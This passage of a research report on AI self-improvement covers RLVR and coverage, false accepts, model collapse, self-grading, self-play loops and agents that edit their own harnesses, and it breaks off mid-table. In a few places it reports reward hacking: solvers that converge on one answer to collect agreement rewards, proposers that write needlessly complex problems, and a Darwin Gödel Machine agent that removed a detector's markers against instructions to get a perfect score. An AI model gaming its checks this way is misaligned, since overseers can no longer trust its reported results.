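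Practice on those problems can also help with harder ones, because the same weights produce the answers to both. If that practice raises the success rate on a hard problem from 1% to 10%, the share of useful groups of sixteen answers rises from 15% to 81%. The model can then learn from the hard problem directly. But if the success rate stays near zero, more rounds of the same training won't help.

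### New ability or easier access to old ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Most of the argument is about coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, which can fall even as accuracy on a single attempt rises.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 16%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves both. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but coverage at 256 attempts falls to 50%.

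Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

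Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. On two competition problems, they also found that the trained model's solutions were already likely outputs of the base model. They concluded that current RLVR does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did expand coverage.

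Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at simple steps. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If its accuracy on each step rises to 70%, that probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

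To test this, Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four invented systems of rules, such as adding numbers written in a cipher. They then gave the models problems that combined two to five operations. The trained models reliably solved 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had previously done well.

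This is good evidence that practice on simple steps can carry over to longer problems. It does not fully contradict Yue and colleagues, because a model that fails 128 times may still succeed with more attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 99% chance in 2,000. Whether the base model "had" the ability therefore depends partly on how many attempts it gets.

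The question of definition matters less for longer problems. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need tens of billions of attempts, on average, to solve a twenty-step problem. If training raised that rate to 95%, it would need about three. No realistic amount of sampling could make up that difference, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something new.

Cai and colleagues tried to expand coverage directly. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The model trained on the teacher's solutions and then practised with RLVR.

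Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable, while about 38 problems that the base models had solved became unsolvable.

The results behind the −0.5 average vary widely. Standard training raised pass@256 by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, and lowered it by 18.2 points for a Llama model on MATH-500. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

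The gain also depended on the teacher's worked solutions, and Cai and colleagues did not test how much those solutions achieved alone. Distillation had expanded coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments, so Cai and colleagues' result does not show that a model could have made the same gain from its own accepted answers.

One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt before training, although DeepSeek had reported a score of 86%. A limit on answer length may have cut off its reasoning, in which case some of its improvement after training could come from learning to finish sooner.

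More recent work suggests that training adds and removes abilities at the same time. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics problems by difficulty and trained copies of a small Qwen model on each group. The table gives pass@128 after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
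| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Hard problems gave the best coverage of the three training sets, though the gains over the starting model were tiny and coverage on Minerva still fell slightly. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems for 2,048 steps, the model solved a growing number of problems it could not solve at the start, but total coverage fell because the model lost the ability to solve easier ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also reports newly solvable problems, offset by a growing number that the model could no longer solve.

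Total coverage can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems, so Yue and colleagues' main measurement cannot rule out new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sceptical side with different evidence. It reports that training changed models' answers without reshaping how they internally represented arithmetic errors.

The losses may also be avoidable. Cursor found that average performance and the best of several attempts both rose throughout training. Its model was far larger than those in the academic experiments, with about a trillion weights, and never trained on the same problem twice. It was also trained on realistic software tasks, and harder ones became more common later. Any of these differences might explain the better result, because Cursor did not test their effects separately.

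On ordinary mathematics, most of the measured gain seems to come from greater reliability. But the claim that RLVR cannot add ability is too strong, because models have learned to solve some problems that they had failed on every earlier attempt.

Lost coverage matters little to someone who asks for one answer, but it can hurt a loop that generates hundreds of answers and has a good checker to choose among them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting both the final score and which problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not.

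### When false accepts become training data

During selection, a false accept gives one user a wrong answer. During training, it teaches the model to give similar wrong answers to everyone.

In the earlier example, a model got hard problems right 1% of the time, and the precision ceiling was 32%. If the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers exactly, it will also be right 32% of the time, up from 1%, even though about two thirds of its training examples were wrong.

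The effect of a second round of filtering and training depends on why the tests made mistakes. If their errors are random, as with flaky tests, the second round raises accuracy to about 96%. But if the tests always accept the same wrong answers, accuracy stays at 32% while the developer sees a pass rate of 100%. Because every answer passes, all the advantages are zero and RLVR can't improve the model further.

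Real checkers probably make both kinds of error, so a developer who trains on accepted answers for several rounds needs to know how often the same mistake passes twice.

Bad reasoning can also pass a check against an answer key if it happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 10% of five-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 28% of the questions right, and 64% of those right answers are lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, 82% of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

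When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to get more training data, the model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those answers made it worse. On addition problems, its written working gradually turned into nonsense and it stopped improving.

RLVR can also make a model's answers depend less on its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how likely the model was to still give the same answer. If the answer is already settled near the start, the rest of the reasoning has little influence on it.

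After training, the reasoning had less influence on the model's answers in 19 of 40 tasks. In tasks where the reasoning ended up having little influence and being too vague for another model to follow, training a model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning behind an accepted answer may therefore not show how the model reached it. A small amount of training on good worked solutions beforehand helped, as did rewarding the model for reasoning that affected its answer.

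### Filtered data and model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make that output less varied. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models lost rare material first and later produced repetitive nonsense, which the researchers called model collapse. A later model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

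A simple example shows why variety disappears. If you fit a bell curve to 100 numbers by the standard method, draw 100 new numbers from that curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% each round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original. Each sample misses some of the extremes, and later rounds cannot recover them.

But developers rarely throw away all their old data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that if each round adds synthetic data to the existing data, the expected error never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting level, however many rounds follow. If each round replaces the data, the error keeps growing.

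*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of filtering for a simplified task with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. Training succeeds if correct examples outnumber wrong ones after filtering, and fails otherwise. In this report's terms, the precision ceiling has to be above 50%. An imperfect checker can therefore be good enough, at least when wrong examples cancel out in training. A language model can learn to reproduce its training errors, so a ceiling just above 50% would be a poor target for such a model.

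Filtering for correctness does not preserve variety. If a model solves a problem by an unusual method 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of sixteen correct solutions will use it. Even a perfect checker cannot add a method that was never sampled. This loss of diversity may partly explain why coverage falls after RLVR. Chen and colleagues list it separately from model collapse. Keeping older data and unusual correct solutions should help with both.

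### Gains on work without a cheap checker

Most work has no answer key, so much of the value of this training depends on whether its benefits carry over to tasks without one. Some plausibly do, since a model that learns to check its arithmetic or go back and correct a mistake could use those habits when writing a business plan. But choosing a good business is a different skill, and practising on mathematics gives a model little feedback on it.

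The direct evidence suggests that training on checkable problems has limited benefits for other tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 beat DeepSeek's earlier V3 model on broad knowledge tests, mainly because it gave better answers to science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions, which are close to the problems it was trained on. R1's training also included rewards from models that predicted human preferences, so its improvements in other areas may not have come from training on checkable problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning learned through RLVR helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems.

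Training on the checkable part of a job can make the rest worse. Cursor noticed that its model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, which tests don't penalise but other programmers would have to read. Cursor sometimes added new rewards when it saw habits like this. That works when somebody notices the problem and can describe it well enough to score it.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) is a useful test of wider ability because people judge the results. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

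That is a large improvement in thirteen months on work that no simple program can grade, and it is strong evidence that recent gains extend beyond mathematics and coding exercises. But it doesn't show that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement. The newer agents may also have had more computing power, better training data, better tools and more feedback from people. Many freelance projects also include things a program can check, such as whether a file opens or code runs, so some of the gain could come from doing those parts better.

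To isolate the effect, a company could give two copies of the same model equal amounts of further training, one on problems with automatic checkers and the other on ordinary text. Both would then attempt the same freelance projects with the same tools, and judges would compare the results without knowing which model produced them.

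## Models that set their own problems and judge their own answers

Training on accepted answers requires problems to practise on and a way to check the answers, and for most work people have to supply at least one of these. A model might supply both by writing its own exercises and grading its own attempts. If that worked well enough, a loop could improve a model at any task without an external signal. So far, models improve somewhat from their own grades, but the gains tend to stop after a few rounds. Several systems that seem to work without outside help rely on a program that runs code.

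### What a model's own grades are worth

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's answers improve when it uses its own grades to choose which to keep. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A third of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is about 13.3 percentage points. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so the paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the first example, the relative gap is 13.3 out of 80, or about 17%.

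Models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each question and graded each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every grading method, even though some of their answers were right. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of compute used to train the model.

Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes much less work than solving one, but it can still be too hard for a smaller model. On puzzles with four rows and four columns, a Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering added 17 points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from it.

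On trivia questions, the gap was under one point at every size tested, although the largest model got 41% of the questions right. A remembered date has no working to recheck, and a model that has learned the wrong date will probably also judge it correct.

Song and colleagues then trained models on the school mathematics answers that the models themselves had accepted, and repeated the process. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. A test suite that always accepts the same wrong answers has the same effect, because filtering a second time removes nothing.

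Coverage over many attempts also fell, perhaps because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. Part of the first round's improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the format the scoring program expected, not from judgement.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

Training a model on its own output, with no outside feedback, cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how it can still help. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. Self-training does some of that search in advance and stores the result in the weights. The paper calls this sharpening, because it shifts probability towards the answers that the model rates most highly.

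Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Sharpening it completely raises its accuracy to 100%. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, sharpening it completely lowers its accuracy to zero.

In experiments, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most probable word at each step. Huang and colleagues also prove that training on filtered answers works when the original model assigns enough probability to good answers. In theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can get around this requirement.

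*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with rewards based on a model's own confidence or preferences. These rewards helped at first when the model's confidence matched its accuracy, but every method eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

The tiny gap on trivia seems to conflict with a later result. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They asked each model for the cure, and separately asked whether a suggested cure was correct. The models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, they became much worse at producing the answers but kept more of their ability to recognise them.

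Davidson and colleagues mainly tested whether a model recognises a right answer when shown one. But in Song and colleagues' experiment, the model could judge only answers it had written itself, so recognising a right answer was no help unless the model had also produced one. A loop could make use of this ability if a search engine or another model supplied candidates the model had not generated.

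Facts that change cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A model that accepts both answers is poor at judging whether a document is out of date.

### Learning logic puzzles from one's own verdicts

Comparing self-training with training on true labels shows how much the model's mistakes as a judge weaken its training. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is who from their statements, and each added person makes the puzzle harder.

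Google's Gemma models wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each solution repeatedly, and were trained to prefer those they had judged correct. In a second method, the model used its own feedback to revise a solution it had rejected. If it accepted the revision, it was trained on the rejected and revised solutions as a pair. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives the better of the two methods for each model.

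| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts | True labels | Share of the true-label gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The smallest model often turned correct solutions into incorrect ones when revising, while the largest did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with true labels. This is good evidence that larger models judge their own answers better, though it covers only one type of puzzle and one family of models.

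The improvement carried over only partly to puzzles with six to eight people. The 1-billion model stayed at or below 1%. The 4-billion model rose from 10% to about 17%, and to 21% after a second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people. With true labels in the second stage, the model reached 30%. The 12-billion model rose only from 24% to 27.5%, but true labels did no better, at 27%. Practising only on easy puzzles evidently limited that model more than its own judgement did.

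Coverage over 32 attempts hardly changed, as the sharpening account predicts. Qi and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on a broader set of problems, including proofs and science questions, many without a checkable answer. Its MATH-500 score rose by only 1.6 points.

### Asking a model to try again

A model can also revise an answer without any training. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models from three providers made fewer and fewer changes over ten rounds of self-criticism. The experiment used the small models GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash and covered 144 sequences of arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks.

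The amount of text that changed between versions fell by 55%, which is weak evidence of failure because a model with a correct answer should stop changing it. Accuracy on arithmetic and code, which matters more, stayed level or fell slightly. DeVilling found that one outside check in the third round increased the amount of change by 28%, but this is also not a measure of accuracy.

Self-criticism may be more useful for improving style. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. They also report that almost every new revision system in their survey bases its criticism on an external source, such as the results of running code or documents it looks up.

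The best recent evidence that models can improve without outside help comes from competition mathematics. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3 models their own previous solution, described it only as a previous attempt, and asked them to solve the problem again. After ten repeats, the accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 53.8% to 63.6% on two 2026 competitions. Accuracy reached only 60.4% when they told the model to check and correct the attempt, and fell to 50.6% when they showed it a solution to a different problem.

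Whether another attempt helps depends on how often it fixes a wrong answer and how often it breaks a right one. If these happen with probabilities r and b, and the current accuracy is A, another attempt raises accuracy when

r × (1 − A) > b × A

and accuracy eventually levels off at r/(r + b). The 4-billion model fixed 3.8% of its wrong answers per attempt and broke 2.0% of its right ones, which gives a limit of about 66%. (At constant rates, ten repeats would reach only about 59%, so the model probably fixed more of its mistakes early on.)

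Wu and colleagues then trained the models on the competition questions, without the answers, using each solution and its revision as guidance. Training and repeated attempts together raised accuracy by an average of 13.9 points across three model sizes and five competitions, 4.8 points more than the best method based on majority votes. The 4-billion-parameter model's most common answer was initially wrong on six problems in one competition. Accuracy on those problems rose from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the most common answer became correct on two of them. Training therefore did more than strengthen the model's preference for its most common answer.

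Much of this improvement was specific to the questions used in training. When the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on one competition and tested on others, its first answers improved by only 2.4 to 3.1 points. The experiments also covered only mathematics and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Test-time Recursive Thinking

Zhuang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Recursive Thinking*, report gains of similar size with stronger models and no training. In each round, the model tries different strategies, picks its best solution and compares the others with it. It then adds notes about what went wrong to a list that it reads in the next round. After eight rounds on 203 hard programming problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 63.5% to 73.9%, and o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%.

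The paper's subtitle calls this self-improvement without external feedback, but the models also wrote tests and ran their programs on them. The models worked out the expected outputs themselves, so those outputs could be wrong. Running a program still provides an external signal, because it reveals crashes, slow code and outputs that differ from what the model expected. Of o4-mini's 10.4-point improvement, 7.4 points came from adding these tests and 3.0 from the strategies and notes.

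By the eighth round, the method had led o4-mini to solve 28% of the problems for the first time, but also to fail another 15% that it had solved with a single plain attempt. However, it eventually solved 36 problems that ten independent attempts had failed to solve. The notes from earlier failures seem to have led o4-mini to approaches that it would rarely have tried otherwise.

In mathematics there was no program to run. Two open models scored 100% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, compared with 96.7% and 93.3% for majority votes over 64 separate attempts. That is a gain of one problem for one model and two for the other, and each model missed a problem in one of three repeated runs. Zhuang and colleagues rightly treat the mathematics results as preliminary.

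These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested revision under different conditions. DeVilling's small 2024 models received little more than an instruction to improve. Wu and colleagues' models could write very long solutions to problems where reworking a step can expose a mistake, and Zhuang and colleagues' models could run their code. Revision seems to work best when the model is strong enough to check its own steps, the problem has steps it can check, and the environment can show when the model is wrong.

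### Letting the model write the problems

A model that writes its own problems also needs the right answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the programming language Python supplies them. One model acts as both the proposer, which writes problems, and the solver, which attempts them. For one type of problem, the loop works like this:

1. The proposer writes a program and an input, such as the median function and the list 4, 1, 3, 2.
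2. Python runs the program and records the output, 2.5.
3. The system refuses the problem if the program fails, and otherwise admits it to the training pool.
4. The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
5. Python compares the prediction with the recorded output. The solver earns 1 if they match.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets two of eight tries right, the reward is 0.75. This favors problems the solver can only just manage and gives no reward for those it can't learn from. The proposer's and solver's rewards both update the same model, which then writes the next problems. In the other two types of problem, the solver must find an input that produces a given output or work out the program itself.

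The "zero data" in the subtitle means no human-written problems or answers. Even so, models with 7 billion weights scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier ones trained on human-selected problems. Their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on code. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

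This was not yet a substitute for ordinary training. In Qi and colleagues' tests, one of the 7-billion-parameter models scored 84.0% on school mathematics and 5.1% on knights-and-knaves puzzles, while the standard instruction-trained Qwen of the same size scored 90.2% and 18.1%. The comparison is not controlled, because the two models were trained very differently.

R-Zero, another proposer-solver system from 2025, treats the solver's majority answer as correct instead of running a program to check it. This makes it usable for problems that Python cannot solve, but the majority can be wrong. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured how often this happens on video questions for which a program can work out the true answers. The majority of eight answers was wrong for 57% of question groups with a 4-billion-weight model and 48% with an 8-billion-weight model. Requiring all eight answers to agree would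 not fix this, because the smaller model gave the same wrong answer all eight times in 21% of the groups.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine as the outside source. Its proposer writes questions that take different numbers of steps to answer, and it gets less reward for easy questions as the solver improves. The loop needs no human-written questions or answers, but it still depends on what people wrote in the documents it searches.

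### Which problems get into the training pool

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a self-play loop like Absolute Zero depends more on its rewards or on which problems it admits. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to predict the output of Python programs it had written. A gate admitted a problem only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, the system admitted any problem it could read.

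They also varied the rewards. The solver's answers earned rewards either for matching Python's output or for matching each other. With the agreement reward, if 12 of 16 answers are the same, each of those 12 earns 12/16, or 0.75, whether or not it is right. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

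To find out whether quirks of Python affected the results, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations. Its programs return a single whole number or an error. The table gives the share of test problems answered correctly.

| Gate | Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Execution | Execution | 0.71 | 0.61 |
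| On | Execution | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Execution | Execution | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Execution | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Execution | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

All three combinations learned with the gate on, but all four, including the one that judged both roles by execution, collapsed on Python when it was off. The collapse also spread to related tasks, such as writing new programs.

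When the solver's reward came from agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, it was earning nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right. When the reward came from execution, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output could change between runs, for example because Python can list a set's members in a different order each time. A correct prediction might then fail to match the recorded output, so the solver could learn very little from the reward.

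That second failure cannot happen in the tiny language, where a program always gives the same result. The solvers judged by execution stayed close to the starting accuracy there even without a gate, because the language already prevented some of the failures a gate would catch. The solvers judged by agreement still got worse.

Pu and colleagues conclude that admission matters more than reward design. Their results support this for their setup, but the gate is an external signal. Even when the model supplied both rewards, Python threw out bad problems, so that run does not show that a model can teach itself unaided. The experiments used only one starting model and lasted at most 700 steps, so the agreement reward might still fail in longer runs, even with the gate on.

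In two of the runs without a gate, the solver was judged by agreement. Surprisingly, it collapsed faster on the Python task when the proposer was judged by Python than when the proposer was judged by its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the Python-judged proposer wrote cleaner problems, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. In the tiny language, however, the run whose proposer was judged by execution finished with higher accuracy (0.38 versus 0.18), so better proposer rewards may not always do harm.

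### A gate that leaks

In practice, a gate will let some bad problems through. In the run where the model supplied both rewards, Pu and colleagues varied the chance that the gate would admit a problem it should have rejected.

| Chance of admitting a bad problem | Accuracy on Python output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

At 5%, test accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. A developer could have used that gap as an early warning, although measuring it requires the true answers. At 40%, the model could no longer do the task it was practising, but its average score on a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer relying on that average would have been falsely reassured.

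The share of bad problems in the pool depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are bad. If half of all proposals are bad, a 40% leak makes 29% of the admitted problems bad. If nine in ten are bad, the same leak makes 78% of them bad. Training on bad problems can also raise the leak rate, because it changes the model that writes the next ones. By contrast, one study that Pu and colleagues cite found that training on a fixed set of problems tolerated up to 15% wrong labels with little loss.

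Relaxing the gate later did not help either. A run that had a strict gate for 150 steps and then a 5% leak reached an accuracy of 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run that had a 5% leak from the start and did almost as well as the strict one. Results may vary a lot from run to run, so the exact point at which training collapses is uncertain.

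### When the proposer stops writing useful problems

A strict gate prevents collapse but does not keep the model improving. In Pu and colleagues' run with execution rewards for both roles, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems were arriving. It then improved more slowly while practising on old ones, and stopped improving at around step 440. By the end of the strict run with self-supplied rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool. Letting in more bad problems did not help, because the model was short of valid problems at the right difficulty.

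A proposer can also write problems that pass the gate because they are valid, but are useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is why self-play often stops improving over long runs. A proposer that is rewarded more for difficult problems learns to write needlessly complicated ones, which count as hard but don't help the solver with anything else. For the median function, it might wrap the calculation in twenty pointless conditions.

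They gave the model a third role, the guide, which scores each new problem on how clean and natural it is and how relevant it is to target problems the solver has not yet solved. In theorem proving with Lean, the new system took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the predicted plateau of their best ordinary reinforcement learning method. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion weights solved more problems than one with 671 billion did with four attempts at each problem.

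Bailey and colleagues used the model's own judgement to pick exercises, so this is evidence that a model can usefully choose what to practise. An occasional bad choice wastes some computing. But the loop started with a set of target theorems, and Lean, which almost never accepts a wrong proof, checked the answers.

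## Systems that rewrite the code and tools they are built from

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, often called the harness. The harness determines what the model reads, which tools it can use and when it stops. Changing the harness is much cheaper than retraining the model, and coding agents are already built to change code.

Because of this, a change to the harness that improves an agent's work can also make the agent better at improving itself. Suppose an agent can edit a file only by rewriting the whole file. It will sometimes damage lines it meant to leave alone, whether it is fixing a customer's median function or its own code. If it builds a tool that replaces one line at a time, it is less likely to introduce errors into either.

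### Searching for programs with an archive

Evolutionary program search, which came before self-editing agents, improves a program without changing the system that writes it. To find the fastest correct median function, it would work like this:

1. An archive stores one working function along with its speed.
2. The search picks a program from the archive, usually a fast one, and asks a language model to edit it.
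3. An evaluator tests the edited program and, if it passes, times it.
4. The program enters the archive with its score, and the search picks again, mostly from the best programs but sometimes from the others.

The archive matters because a good idea can score badly at first. For example, quickselect finds a median without sorting the whole list, but a first attempt at it in plain Python could easily be slower than Python's built-in sort, which runs as compiled code. A search that kept only the fastest program would discard that attempt, while an archive keeps it so that a later edit can speed it up.

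Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this method well known in 2023. One of its programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, 16 more than the previous record. The result was new mathematics but did not improve FunSearch itself.

AlphaEvolve, its successor, has improved the systems Google uses to build AI. It sped up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, by 23%. That shortened training for Google's Gemini models by about 1%, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026). AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Google's original description gave no figure for the saving.

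Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the training result feeds back into the improver, but only weakly. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. If the new kernel runs at 1.23 times the old speed, it takes 19% less time, so a 1% saving overall means the old kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

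The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to the agent's own code. Its first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from the archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version attempted 10 benchmark tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest versions went on to 200.

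On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% over a run of about two weeks. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the gain came from the harness. The agents added finer editing tools, and they made several attempts at each task before asking a model to choose the best one.

The archive was essential. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always edit its latest working version, it reached only 23%. Always editing the highest-scoring version gave 39.7%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their own parents.

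Some of the apparent improvement was specific to the tasks used for selection. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 selection tasks but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, a gain about a third smaller.

Other tests gave mixed results. The harness developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the same harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. But the harness developed on Polyglot added only about one point on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues switched to either of two Claude models, so some of its features may have helped only the model it was developed with.

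A separate experiment tested whether the system could stop its agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them.

### AIDE² and its held-out results

Weco, a company that builds AI research agents, announced AIDE² in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. The inner agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model, and edits the code until its budget runs out. The outer agent edits the inner agent's harness. In the main run, the inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent Claude Opus 4.7.

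Each version of the inner agent had the same dollar budget for each task, which covered using the model and running its solutions. The tasks involved machine learning, contest-style optimisation and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent could see a public score while it worked, but AIDE² graded it on private data and kept a rewrite only if its average private grade beat the previous best.

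In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is not good evidence that they built on one another, because 100 unrelated versions could produce about as many by chance. In 100 random draws from a single distribution, the best value so far rises about four times after the first draw, on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over all three runs was also about four.

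Results on four benchmarks that had no influence on selection are more informative:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest optimisation | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
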